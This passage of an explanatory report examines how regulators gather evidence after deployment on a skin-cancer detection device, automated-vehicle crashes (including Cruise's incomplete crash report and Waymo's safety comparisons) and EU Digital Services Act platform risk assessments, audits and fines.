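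No results from the required study seem to be public. DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025), published 22 months after the authorisation, includes a study of the device on darker skin, but its list of key studies doesn't identify it or any other study as the one FDA required. The company may have sent FDA results that neither has published, but a doctor with Black patients can't use unpublished results and would have to rely on the warning in the instructions.

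More testing might also show how consistent the device is. When doctors scanned the same lesion twice before authorisation, a "Monitor" result was repeated only about 46 percent of the time. Results that flagged a lesion were repeated much more often. A busy doctor seems unlikely to file an adverse event report because two scans disagreed.

### New requirements in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices and asked the public how to measure their performance in real-world use, but neither step requires manufacturers to measure anything. The draft guidance discusses plans for monitoring devices after release to detect drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025).

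In March 2026, FDA introduced a binding requirement, but only for a narrow group of products. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) moved skin-cancer software for dermatologists from the high-risk class to the moderate-risk class, so new products of this kind can now use the 510(k) process. In return, manufacturers must supply data from real use after release, unless FDA decides that the evidence from before release is good enough. The order grew out of a 2022 proposal, not the request for comment, and it doesn't cover DermaSensor, which is for doctors other than dermatologists.

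FDA's outside advisers had doubts about the change. Most thought there was too little information about how well these devices work in practice, and some wanted mandatory monitoring. FDA replied that it had enough information, citing the approval file of an older device called MelaFind, published research, and its own databases of adverse events and recalls.

The databases only weakly support that claim. They can reveal kinds of failure but, as FDA's warning about MAUDE implies, not how often a device misses a melanoma. There were also only two authorised devices to learn from, and one, MelaFind, is no longer available in the United States, according to DermaSensor.

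The advisers also raised the risk of drift. FDA answered that both devices have fixed algorithms, which do not change with use. This only partly addresses the concern, because the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed became less accurate even though nobody had altered them. FDA did accept that the accuracy of doctors using such a device may change over time, which is partly why it added the requirement for data after release.

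The requirement could produce error rates for a named device, which adverse event reports can't, including rates for groups that the earlier studies barely covered. How much it produces will depend on how often FDA waives it and whether manufacturers have to publish the results.

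## Crash reports for automated vehicles

Companies that make or run automated vehicles in the United States have to report crashes to a federal agency. Like the medical device reports, these don't include the total amount of use, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate from them alone. But one company, Waymo, publishes how many miles its driverless cars have driven, which lets researchers compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

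### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order on crash reports in June 2021. It issued the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), under a vehicle safety law that lets it order anyone to file reports. The law treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so the maker must recall software that has a safety defect. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find such defects, not to measure crash rates.

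The order covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, which do all of the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash merely because the software switched off right before impact.

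The most serious crashes are those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle needs towing. Companies originally had a day to report these crashes, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The 2025 amendment relaxed this deadline and several other rules.

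| | Before the 2025 amendment | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Report within a day | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes, automated driving systems | Any damage | Damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |
| Level 2 crashes serious only because a vehicle needed towing | Report | No report |
| Months without a reportable crash | Report anyway | No report |

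Each report lists the company, vehicle model, month, and road conditions, and includes a written narrative of the crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for. If the version is withheld, outsiders can't attribute a crash to particular software.

NHTSA lists the companies that must report crashes under its order, so a company can't decide for itself that it is exempt. Fines can reach $27,874 a day per violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order lasts until April 2028, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to make it permanent.

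### California's collision and disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report any crash that causes injury or damage. It also made them report disengagements, the moments when a human test driver takes over or the system gives up control.

Disengagements are a poor measure of safety. A cautious test driver who takes over early records more of them than one who waits, and a company can lower its total by testing on empty roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also doesn't require disengagement reports from vehicles operating under a deployment permit, so the data don't cover the period that a post-deployment study would examine.

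The California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures, and in April 2026 it announced new rules (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules expand reporting on system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

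### Why more crashes can mean a safer fleet

The federal order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far these drive. Suppose two robotaxi companies file reports for the same year:

| Invented example | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 60 | 12 |
| Miles driven | 40 million | 3 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.5 | 4.0 |

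Company A has five times as many crashes as Company B but less than half the crash rate. Only the number of crashes would appear in the federal data.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they know about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some carmakers get data from the vehicle almost immediately, while others may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. If Company B learned of only half its crashes, its true rate would be 8 per million miles. A carmaker could therefore look safer by installing worse equipment for sending crash data. NHTSA advises caution in comparing companies.

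This is mostly a problem for Level 2 systems, because private owners drive those cars. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla received data mainly on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in about 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. In 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had filed some crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

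Getting a fair count of crashes takes a lot of work, even for driverless cars. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same event, so these came down to 977 incidents. They then removed about a quarter of the incidents because the car wasn't on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no real crash, as when one car scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

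The researchers read the narratives of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22 percent). Companies had redacted something in nearly every narrative and blacked out some entirely.

Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars and 41 involved those of its rival Cruise. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Cruise's rate was lower than Waymo's only if its cars drove more than 32 million driverless miles in that period, and the federal reports don't show whether they did.

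*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it could include every company that files reports. But a fleet with a larger share of rear-end collisions may have more of them per mile or just fewer crashes of other kinds.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Nearly all of these crashes happened before the Standing General Order, and several had been in the news, so the order didn't prompt the investigation.

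The required crash reports helped enlarge NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. By the end, the agency had examined 956 crashes, using those reports along with complaints and data it had demanded from Tesla. The most important evidence was video, driving logs and other detailed data from individual cars. In many crashes, an attentive driver would have had several seconds to see the hazard and react. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road.

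In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update that added warnings. NHTSA later opened a second inquiry to determine whether the update was adequate, partly because cars with the update had crashed.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

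Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging. California's DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and only then obtained the full video from Cruise. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

The car's video showed the decisive fact, but Cruise left it out of the required crash report. The order made that omission punishable, and Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. Two months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

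The case shows how much a reader's understanding of a crash depends on the narrative, which the company writes and can ask NHTSA to withhold. Someone who read only Cruise's first reports would have thought that a human driver caused the crash and that the robotaxi happened to be in the next lane.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo's first recall followed two minor crashes in Phoenix in December 2023, when two of its cars hit the same improperly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Relying on data from its own cars, Waymo traced the problem to how its software predicted the truck's movement.

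The required reports probably mattered most in Waymo's May 2025 recall over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The order required Waymo to report these collisions, however minor, and NHTSA had been investigating them for a year. Each could have seemed like a one-off mistake, but together they pointed to a weakness in the software.

Another recall, in December 2025, concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA began investigating after the media reported on a video from Atlanta, and the school district in Austin supplied more cases recorded by cameras on its buses. The cars had not hit anyone, so the federal order did not require reports of these incidents.

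California's November 11, 2026 ban on Waymo cars on freeways also resulted from dangerous driving that involved no reported collision. Six days earlier, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and the cars' repeated entry into construction zones.

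In the second incident, police were present and the video was public, so nobody needed a crash report to learn of it. It is unclear how the DMV first heard about the cars in the construction closure. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had occurred there. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states too, and that it had now halted them in California twice that year over safety problems.

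### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

Waymo regularly updates its own comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads. Over that distance, the difference is 841 injury crashes.

Waymo's crashes come from its federal reports. The human figure, or benchmark, takes more work:

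1. Researchers take police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the first figure would make Waymo look twice as bad as it is.
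3. They raise the number of injury crashes because people don't report about 32 percent of them to the police. If the police know of 68 crashes, the true number is about 100.
4. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

Adjusting the benchmark for where a fleet drives can change the result a lot. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The city's average is 3. If a robotaxi company does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5. A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would have a higher crash rate than the city's average but a lower one than people driving in the same places.

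The IIHS study provides an independent comparison. Its benchmark covers whole urban areas and makes no correction for crashes that people failed to report.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, crashes a person would report to police, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| IIHS, injury crashes, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, injury crashes, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
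| Waymo, crashes in which any airbag inflated | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, crashes with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Teoh and colleagues included their "maybe" cases in Waymo's crash rate. If they had included only the 25 crashes they were sure about, the rate would have been 0.5 per million miles, 88 percent below the human rate.

### Objections to the comparison

Human under-reporting is a problem for any such comparison. The correction for it could be wrong, because the 32 percent is a national estimate and may not fit the cities where Waymo drives. But without the correction, the human benchmark would fall only from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent below it. The airbag comparison has no such correction and shows about the same difference as the injury comparison.

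The choice of area matters more than under-reporting. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Under-reporting explains only a small part of this gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo's benchmark focuses on the dense streets where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the wider urban area. Comparing Waymo's higher crash rate (0.67) with the lower IIHS benchmark (1.49) shows how much the choice could matter overall. Waymo's rate would still be 55 percent lower, even though this comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury in its crashes but only police-reported ones for humans.

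Critics can also argue that Waymo drives on easier roads. Both studies exclude freeways for human drivers too, but the remaining roads may still differ. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Correcting for this would require mileage by speed limit, which nobody has. Waymo replies that using the same areas accounts for many differences in driving conditions, but concedes that it can't adjust for time of day.

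*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing that Waymo's cars also had no passenger for nearly half of their recent miles in California. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the rate of injury crashes. Waymo points out that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figures are therefore better evidence here than the injury figures.

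The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends including them because it wants to know how its cars change safety on today's roads. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, careful taxi driver would need a different comparison, and no public mileage data exists for such drivers.

Waymo has an interest in the results of its own studies, but it publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations, and it must report its injury crashes to NHTSA regardless of how they affect its figures. The IIHS study is more reassuring because outsiders chose the method, though they also relied on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. If a company can stop publishing its mileage when its record gets worse, the public may lose access to the crash rate when it is most needed.

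The results also have limits that no benchmark can fix. Waymo combines data from all its software versions, so a fault in the newest one might not show in the average. It leaves out crashes that its cars may have helped cause without making contact, because police data omit such vehicles too. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have roughly six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A fleet half as deadly would have about three, and that difference could easily be chance.

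The 82 percent figure is strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than people do on city streets. It doesn't apply to freeways, where California banned the cars, so it can't show whether they recognise a construction closure at 65 miles per hour.

### Getting mileage from everyone else

In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location and to stop companies from redacting entire crash narratives. IIHS's own study relied on reading hundreds of these narratives. That is already slow, and Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as fleets grow, so they also want NHTSA to record crash type and damage in standard categories.

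Carmakers can supply mileage data for driver assistance systems as well. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, pooled such data from several manufacturers, some of it directly from the cars and some from visits to dealers. Despite these differences, the results agreed with earlier studies of how well the systems work.

California's new rules require companies to report miles travelled, so researchers may be able to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors there if the state publishes the figures in enough detail.

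## Risk assessments and audits of large platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to study harms such as damage to elections or to children's wellbeing. These are much harder to measure than car crashes, which researchers can count and divide by miles driven. The Act lets each platform choose its own method.

The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, decides which services qualify and publishes the list. The list includes TikTok, X, Booking.com and Pornhub, and in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their inclusion in court, so far without success. Companies can't quietly decide that the Act doesn't cover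 them, as employers can under New York's hiring law, and anyone can check the list to see which services are covered.

### The yearly cycle

1. The platform assesses its systemic risks (Article 34). These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's wellbeing. The assessment has to consider the design of the service and its algorithms as well as how people use it.
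2. The platform takes measures against these risks and describes them (Article 35). The measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective.
3. An independent auditor, whom the platform chooses and pays, checks whether it has met these and other duties (Article 37).
4. The platform publishes the assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit (Article 42). It can first remove confidential information, although regulators get the full version.

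The public therefore reads the assessments late. Snapchat and YouTube wrote theirs in August 2023 and published them in late 2024. In that first round, 19 of the 25 services then on the list published reports. The other six had joined the list after those 19, so their first reports weren't due yet.

### How a platform scores a risk

Most large social media platforms score each risk twice, once for the inherent risk, before controls such as filters and human moderators, and once for the residual risk that remains after them. Each score is supposed to combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a study for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, compared these scores.

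In its 2024 assessment of illegal content, Pinterest rated the probability 2 ("possible") and the severity 3 ("significant") on four-level scales, which made the inherent risk medium. It then rated the effectiveness of its controls and concluded that the residual risk was low.

None of these ratings is a measurement. "Possible" could mean one illegal image in a thousand views or one in a million, and a drop from medium to low doesn't show how many illegal images the controls stopped.

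Meta's scores for the same year raise more questions. A higher tier means a higher risk.

| Type of illegal content | Facebook, before and after controls | Instagram, before and after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Copyright and similar infringement | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

Facebook's controls lowered the risk from child abuse material by three tiers and the risk from pirated films by none, leaving both in the same tier. The copyright controls may hardly work, or they may reduce the risk too little to move it to the next tier. Meta's summary of the scores doesn't show which, because it doesn't give separate ratings for probability and severity.

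Suppose that without controls, 40 in every 10,000 views on each of two platforms would be of hate speech. One company's filters reduce this to 20, and the other's to 2. If each company defines its own tiers, both can report a drop from tier 4 to tier 2.

The scales also differ between companies. Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no scale. The direction of the scales varies too. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, a review by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, notes that X puts its highest residual risks in Tier 1 and doesn't disclose the thresholds between tiers. TikTok gave a single residual rating, "medium", for its effects on all fundamental rights, so readers can't tell whether it was more worried about privacy or free expression.

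### The gap around recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. The Act specifically requires platforms to consider how these systems affect the risks. The assessments could have been most informative on this subject, because a platform knows far more about its own recommender than any outsider does.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), a review of the first 19 reports, found that many focused on what users post and neglected the platform's design. Snap wrote seven pages on physical and mental wellbeing but mostly discussed content. It didn't consider whether Quick Add, a Snapchat feature that suggests new contacts, could put children at risk by recommending adults to them.

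YouTube considered whether its features could cause addictive behaviour in children and listed screen-time limits among its countermeasures, but it didn't report whether the limits reduce that risk. TikTok also highlighted a screen-time tool, but neither its assessment nor its audit examined whether the tool works. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, documents from US lawsuits show that TikTok's own teams believed such tools would have little effect on harmful use by minors. TikTok apparently had relevant evidence that readers of its risk assessment never saw.

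The institute wants platforms to include the results of user surveys and product experiments, which many already run. For example, a platform could give a screen-time reminder to a random half of its teenage users. If they then average 89 minutes a day and the other half average 90, the reminder barely reduces screen time. Without that result, the platform could still list the reminder as a control and lower its residual risk rating.

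In *From First to Second Iteration*, the civil liberties group Liberties (2026) examined the reports published in late 2025 and found the same gap in how platforms assess risks to elections and public debate. Platforms mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign governments that spread disinformation, and treated their own ranking systems as neutral tools that others might misuse. They published no figures on how much their systems amplify political content or on the variety of content each user sees.

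Liberties rated how well outsiders could judge whether each company's countermeasures work, on a scale from "very weak" to "very strong". Meta got "very weak", and Google and LinkedIn got "weak". These ratings are also judgements, but Liberties lists the questions behind them, such as whether a platform discloses its starting figures and error rates. LinkedIn did somewhat better than Meta and Google on design because it considered whether its feed could make harm worse. LinkedIn largely concluded that its professional focus lowers the risk.

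### Figures that don't measure the risk

Many of the numbers in the reports can't support the conclusions that platforms draw from them. For example, TikTok presents its proactive removals (videos it removes before anyone reports them) as a sign that its moderation works. ECNL objects that the number of removals means little without an estimate of how much illegal content there was.

Removing 900,000 illegal videos leaves 100,000 online if there were 1 million, but 8.1 million if there were 9 million. A platform can estimate the total by having moderators check a random sample of the videos that people watched.

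X cites an accuracy of about 99 percent for a label that restricts a post's reach. Users appealed against about 2 percent of these labels, and X reversed 1 percent of the appealed labels. The accuracy figure therefore covers only labels that users appealed. If a tenth of the remaining labels were also wrong, accuracy would be about 90 percent, but X's calculation would still give 99. ECNL also points out that results for this one label can't show how well X prevents illegal content in general.

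Other figures, which ECNL took from the transparency reports that the Act separately requires, suggest problems that the risk assessments don't discuss. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation decisions and reversed 247,357 of them, or 51 percent. TikTok received over 3 million complaints and restored about 1.3 million items, or 43 percent, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98 percent accurate.

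ECNL counts every reversal as an error and calls the error rate high, but the share of appeals that succeed can be much higher than the share of all decisions that are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when the platform has made a mistake. If TikTok removed 100 million items, 2 million of them by mistake, it could have 1.3 million successful appeals and still be 98 percent accurate. Still, more than a million wrongly removed posts could matter for free expression, and ECNL is right that a risk assessment should have examined them.

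### Later rounds

ECNL compared three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The second and third rounds were better organised and easier to read. Every platform except YouTube now includes a separate section on fundamental rights in its report, which most first-round reports lacked. The platforms also increasingly admit that automated moderation can do harm by removing legitimate posts. But ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the reports' content, even though each is more than 100 pages long.

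Facebook, for instance, listed ways its moderation "can" harm users but didn't report how often it had done so that year. The report's section on consultations named topics such as the safety of women and minors, but didn't explain what outside groups had told the company or what the company changed as a result. Liberties found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical, although Instagram has more young users and its political content depends more on influencers.

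Most of the 2026 reports came out in the last few weeks. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, and that Snapchat added risks to its report, including criminals recruiting children through the app. This suggests that specific guidance can influence what companies write about, though a company can cite a guideline without measuring whether children are safer.

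Most companies treated generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but it now appears throughout their assessments. TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear what share of the AI-generated content on TikTok this covers. ECNL found that the figures on removals also lacked a total to compare them with.

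X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images that people make elsewhere and then post on X. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. Watolla had noticed that X's 2024 report similarly stressed that bad actors "may stay a step ahead" of the platform's controls.

### What the auditors concluded

For each duty, the auditor can reach a positive conclusion, a positive one with comments (the platform complied but should improve something) or a negative one. If the auditor can't get enough evidence to judge a duty, it has to explain why. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if the platform failed even one duty.

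A platform with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each of 40 duties would pass all of them only 13 percent of the time. A company that mostly complies is therefore still likely to receive a negative overall opinion. Similarly, many of New York's bias audits contain a low ratio, although few of the ratios are low.

Wikipedia was the only one of the 19 services audited in 2024 whose audit contained no negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A year later, every service on the list except Temu and XNXX published an audit on schedule. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits in this second set, which cover 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG sells audits and Compact is an audit firm's magazine. Both have an interest in presenting the audits as worthwhile, so there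 is more reason to distrust their views on audit quality than their counts of published results.

Auditors' conclusions on single duties are more useful than their overall opinions. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The finding shows that a paid auditor can contradict its client, though Pornhub still didn't add the checks.

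In the first half of 2026, the Commission also objected to Pornhub's age gate, which relies on users to state their own age. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), an overview by a campaign group, reports that the Commission criticised Pornhub's risk assessment as well.

A more common problem is that audits add little evidence of their own. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that auditors in the first round largely chose their own approaches and reported few specific metrics. It concluded that the assessments and audits together had provided no new information about the platforms' risks or whether their countermeasures worked. It still called the reports an important step, because major platforms had never had to publish such assessments in Europe before.

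### The regulators' own overview

The European Board for Digital Services brings together the national regulators that help enforce the Act. Each year, the Board and the Commission must publish an overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best ways to reduce them. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reports that regulators had spent the previous 12 months reviewing the platforms' documents for the first overview.

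Such an overview could fix some of the weaknesses of the individual reports, because a regulator that reads them all can compare which platforms report a risk, which ignore it, and which countermeasures come with evidence. Watolla argues that the first overview did little of this comparison. It follows the Act's four categories of risk, in the same order, and doesn't work out which risks are most common or how they differ between countries. It lists countermeasures without judging whether they work, and rarely lets readers trace a claim to a particular platform or study.

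Watolla's criticism that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised is less convincing. She quotes the Board's statement that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", but that seems to mean the opposite, that the Board listed possible risks without establishing which had caused harm. Even on that reading, the overview is of limited use, since a list of possible harms can't show which ones need attention first.

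Liberties worried that the Board's refusal to judge anyone's compliance would look like patience, and that platforms would respond only by improving their paperwork. The Commission's fines later in 2026 have made that worry less pressing. The Board and the Commission published a second overview in July 2026, according to Civility Bureau's *Towards Continuous Intelligence on Online Risks* (2026).

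### Researchers' access to data and the fine on X

Article 40 of the Act lets outside researchers study platforms without relying on the platforms' own assessments. Eligible researchers can ask a platform for access to data that are already public, such as posts and their like counts. For data that aren't public, a national regulator first has to vet the researchers and their project. The Commission adopted detailed rules for access to non-public data in 2025.

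The second route matters most for recommender systems. Public data can show how many posts about self-harm exist, but finding out whether the recommender showed them to 14-year-olds requires records of what each group of users saw.

According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its inadequate public database of advertisements and its barriers to researchers. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* says these barriers undermined research into several systemic risks in the EU.

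Goodwin describes an inquiry that began with X's risk assessment reports and continued with requests for information. But the three breaches concerned features and procedures that the Commission could examine directly, not the quality of the risk assessment, so the fine is weak evidence that the assessments are useful.

The European Commission's decision (2026) has a section on X's argument about what its independent audit had concluded, but the Commission still found a breach.

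These details are public because the US House Judiciary Committee released the Commission's decision on X in January 2026. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission had not published the decision and generally keeps evidence from its investigations confidential. An investigation may therefore produce better evidence than a risk assessment, but researchers usually can't use it.

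X has promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, stop banning them from collecting it automatically, and process applications faster. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Board considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission asked X to take account of several further points and accepted the plan in July. X has until January 2027 to carry it out, more than three years after the Commission opened formal proceedings.

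### What the other cases rested on

In other cases, the risk assessment was central. The table lists the evidence for the main cases of this kind. A preliminary finding is like a charge in that the company can still see the file and reply before the Commission decides. In a final decision, the Commission can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

| Case | Stage | Platform's own risk reports | Other evidence |
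|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design (2026) | Preliminary finding | Yes | Internal data and documents, information requests, published research, expert interviews |
| Temu, illegal products (May 2026) | €200 million fine | 2024 report and interim 2025 report | Information requests, third parties, test purchases, customs and market surveillance data |
| AliExpress, illegal products (July 2026) | €550 million fine | 2023 and 2024 reports | Information requests, third parties, the Commission's own investigations |
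| Meta, scam advertisements (December 2026) | Preliminary finding | First four yearly reports | Information requests, public evidence, complaints passed on by three national regulators |

According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace. It also failed to examine properly whether its recommender system and influencer programme could spread illegal products.

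The Commission then had an independent organisation buy and test products from Temu. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a chemical or had small parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Temu had therefore seriously underestimated how often its customers were likely to come across illegal products.

The Commission's announcement doesn't give the number of products tested or the exact failure rates, and it describes the chargers as "selected", so the results may not represent everything on Temu. But the test shows that a marketplace can measure this risk with ordinary methods. Buying and testing 100 randomly chosen chargers would have cost Temu very little compared with the fine. If 60 had failed, Temu could have been fairly confident that between 50 and 70 percent of the chargers on its site were unsafe.

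In the similar AliExpress case, the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes failures in both assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products. The Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026) reports that the problems with the assessment involved inadequate staffing, the effects of the recommender and advertising systems, and flawed measurements. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* lists the company's own risk assessments first among the evidence.

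The Commission examined TikTok features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. *DSA tracker #7*, from the newsletter datalawgy, quotes the Commission's description of its evidence, which includes internal documents and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction as well as TikTok's risk reports. The Commission has made a similar preliminary finding about the design of Facebook and Instagram.

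In another preliminary finding, the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports that Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence on how many of these children use Facebook and Instagram. Readers of Meta's assessment could have discovered this only by looking at that evidence separately.

The European Commission made more use of the reports in its newest case, from December 3. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements, including ones in which AI-generated versions of public figures recommend investments. Meta had identified the risk itself, and Watolla notes that its 2024 assessments added a category for deceptive content. The Commission observed that the risk stayed "largely unchanged" over Meta's first four yearly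 reports, which no single report could have shown, and this supported its view that Meta had failed to learn from experience.

*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (European Commission) describes a settlement over how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. A regulator can check reporting and appeal tools by trying to use them, so a case like this doesn't need a risk assessment.

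### How weak reports can still help a regulator

The assessments have helped the Commission mainly by making companies state their view of the risks in writing. The Commission could compare Temu's view with the chargers and toys bought in the test purchases. Because a poor assessment is itself a breach, the Commission could fine Temu without proving that a particular product had injured someone. Without the duty to assess risks, the test purchases would still have revealed unsafe products, but this fine would have had no legal basis.

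The reports can also help a regulator decide what to ask next. If a platform lists screen-time reminders as a control, the Commission can demand the results of its experiments with them. Liberties sees this as a weakness, because when a platform leaves out the evidence, the Commission has to obtain it, which the yearly reports were supposed to make unnecessary. That criticism is fair, especially since the Commission can't investigate every claim by every service on its list. The public is worse off, because researchers and users can't demand internal documents at all.

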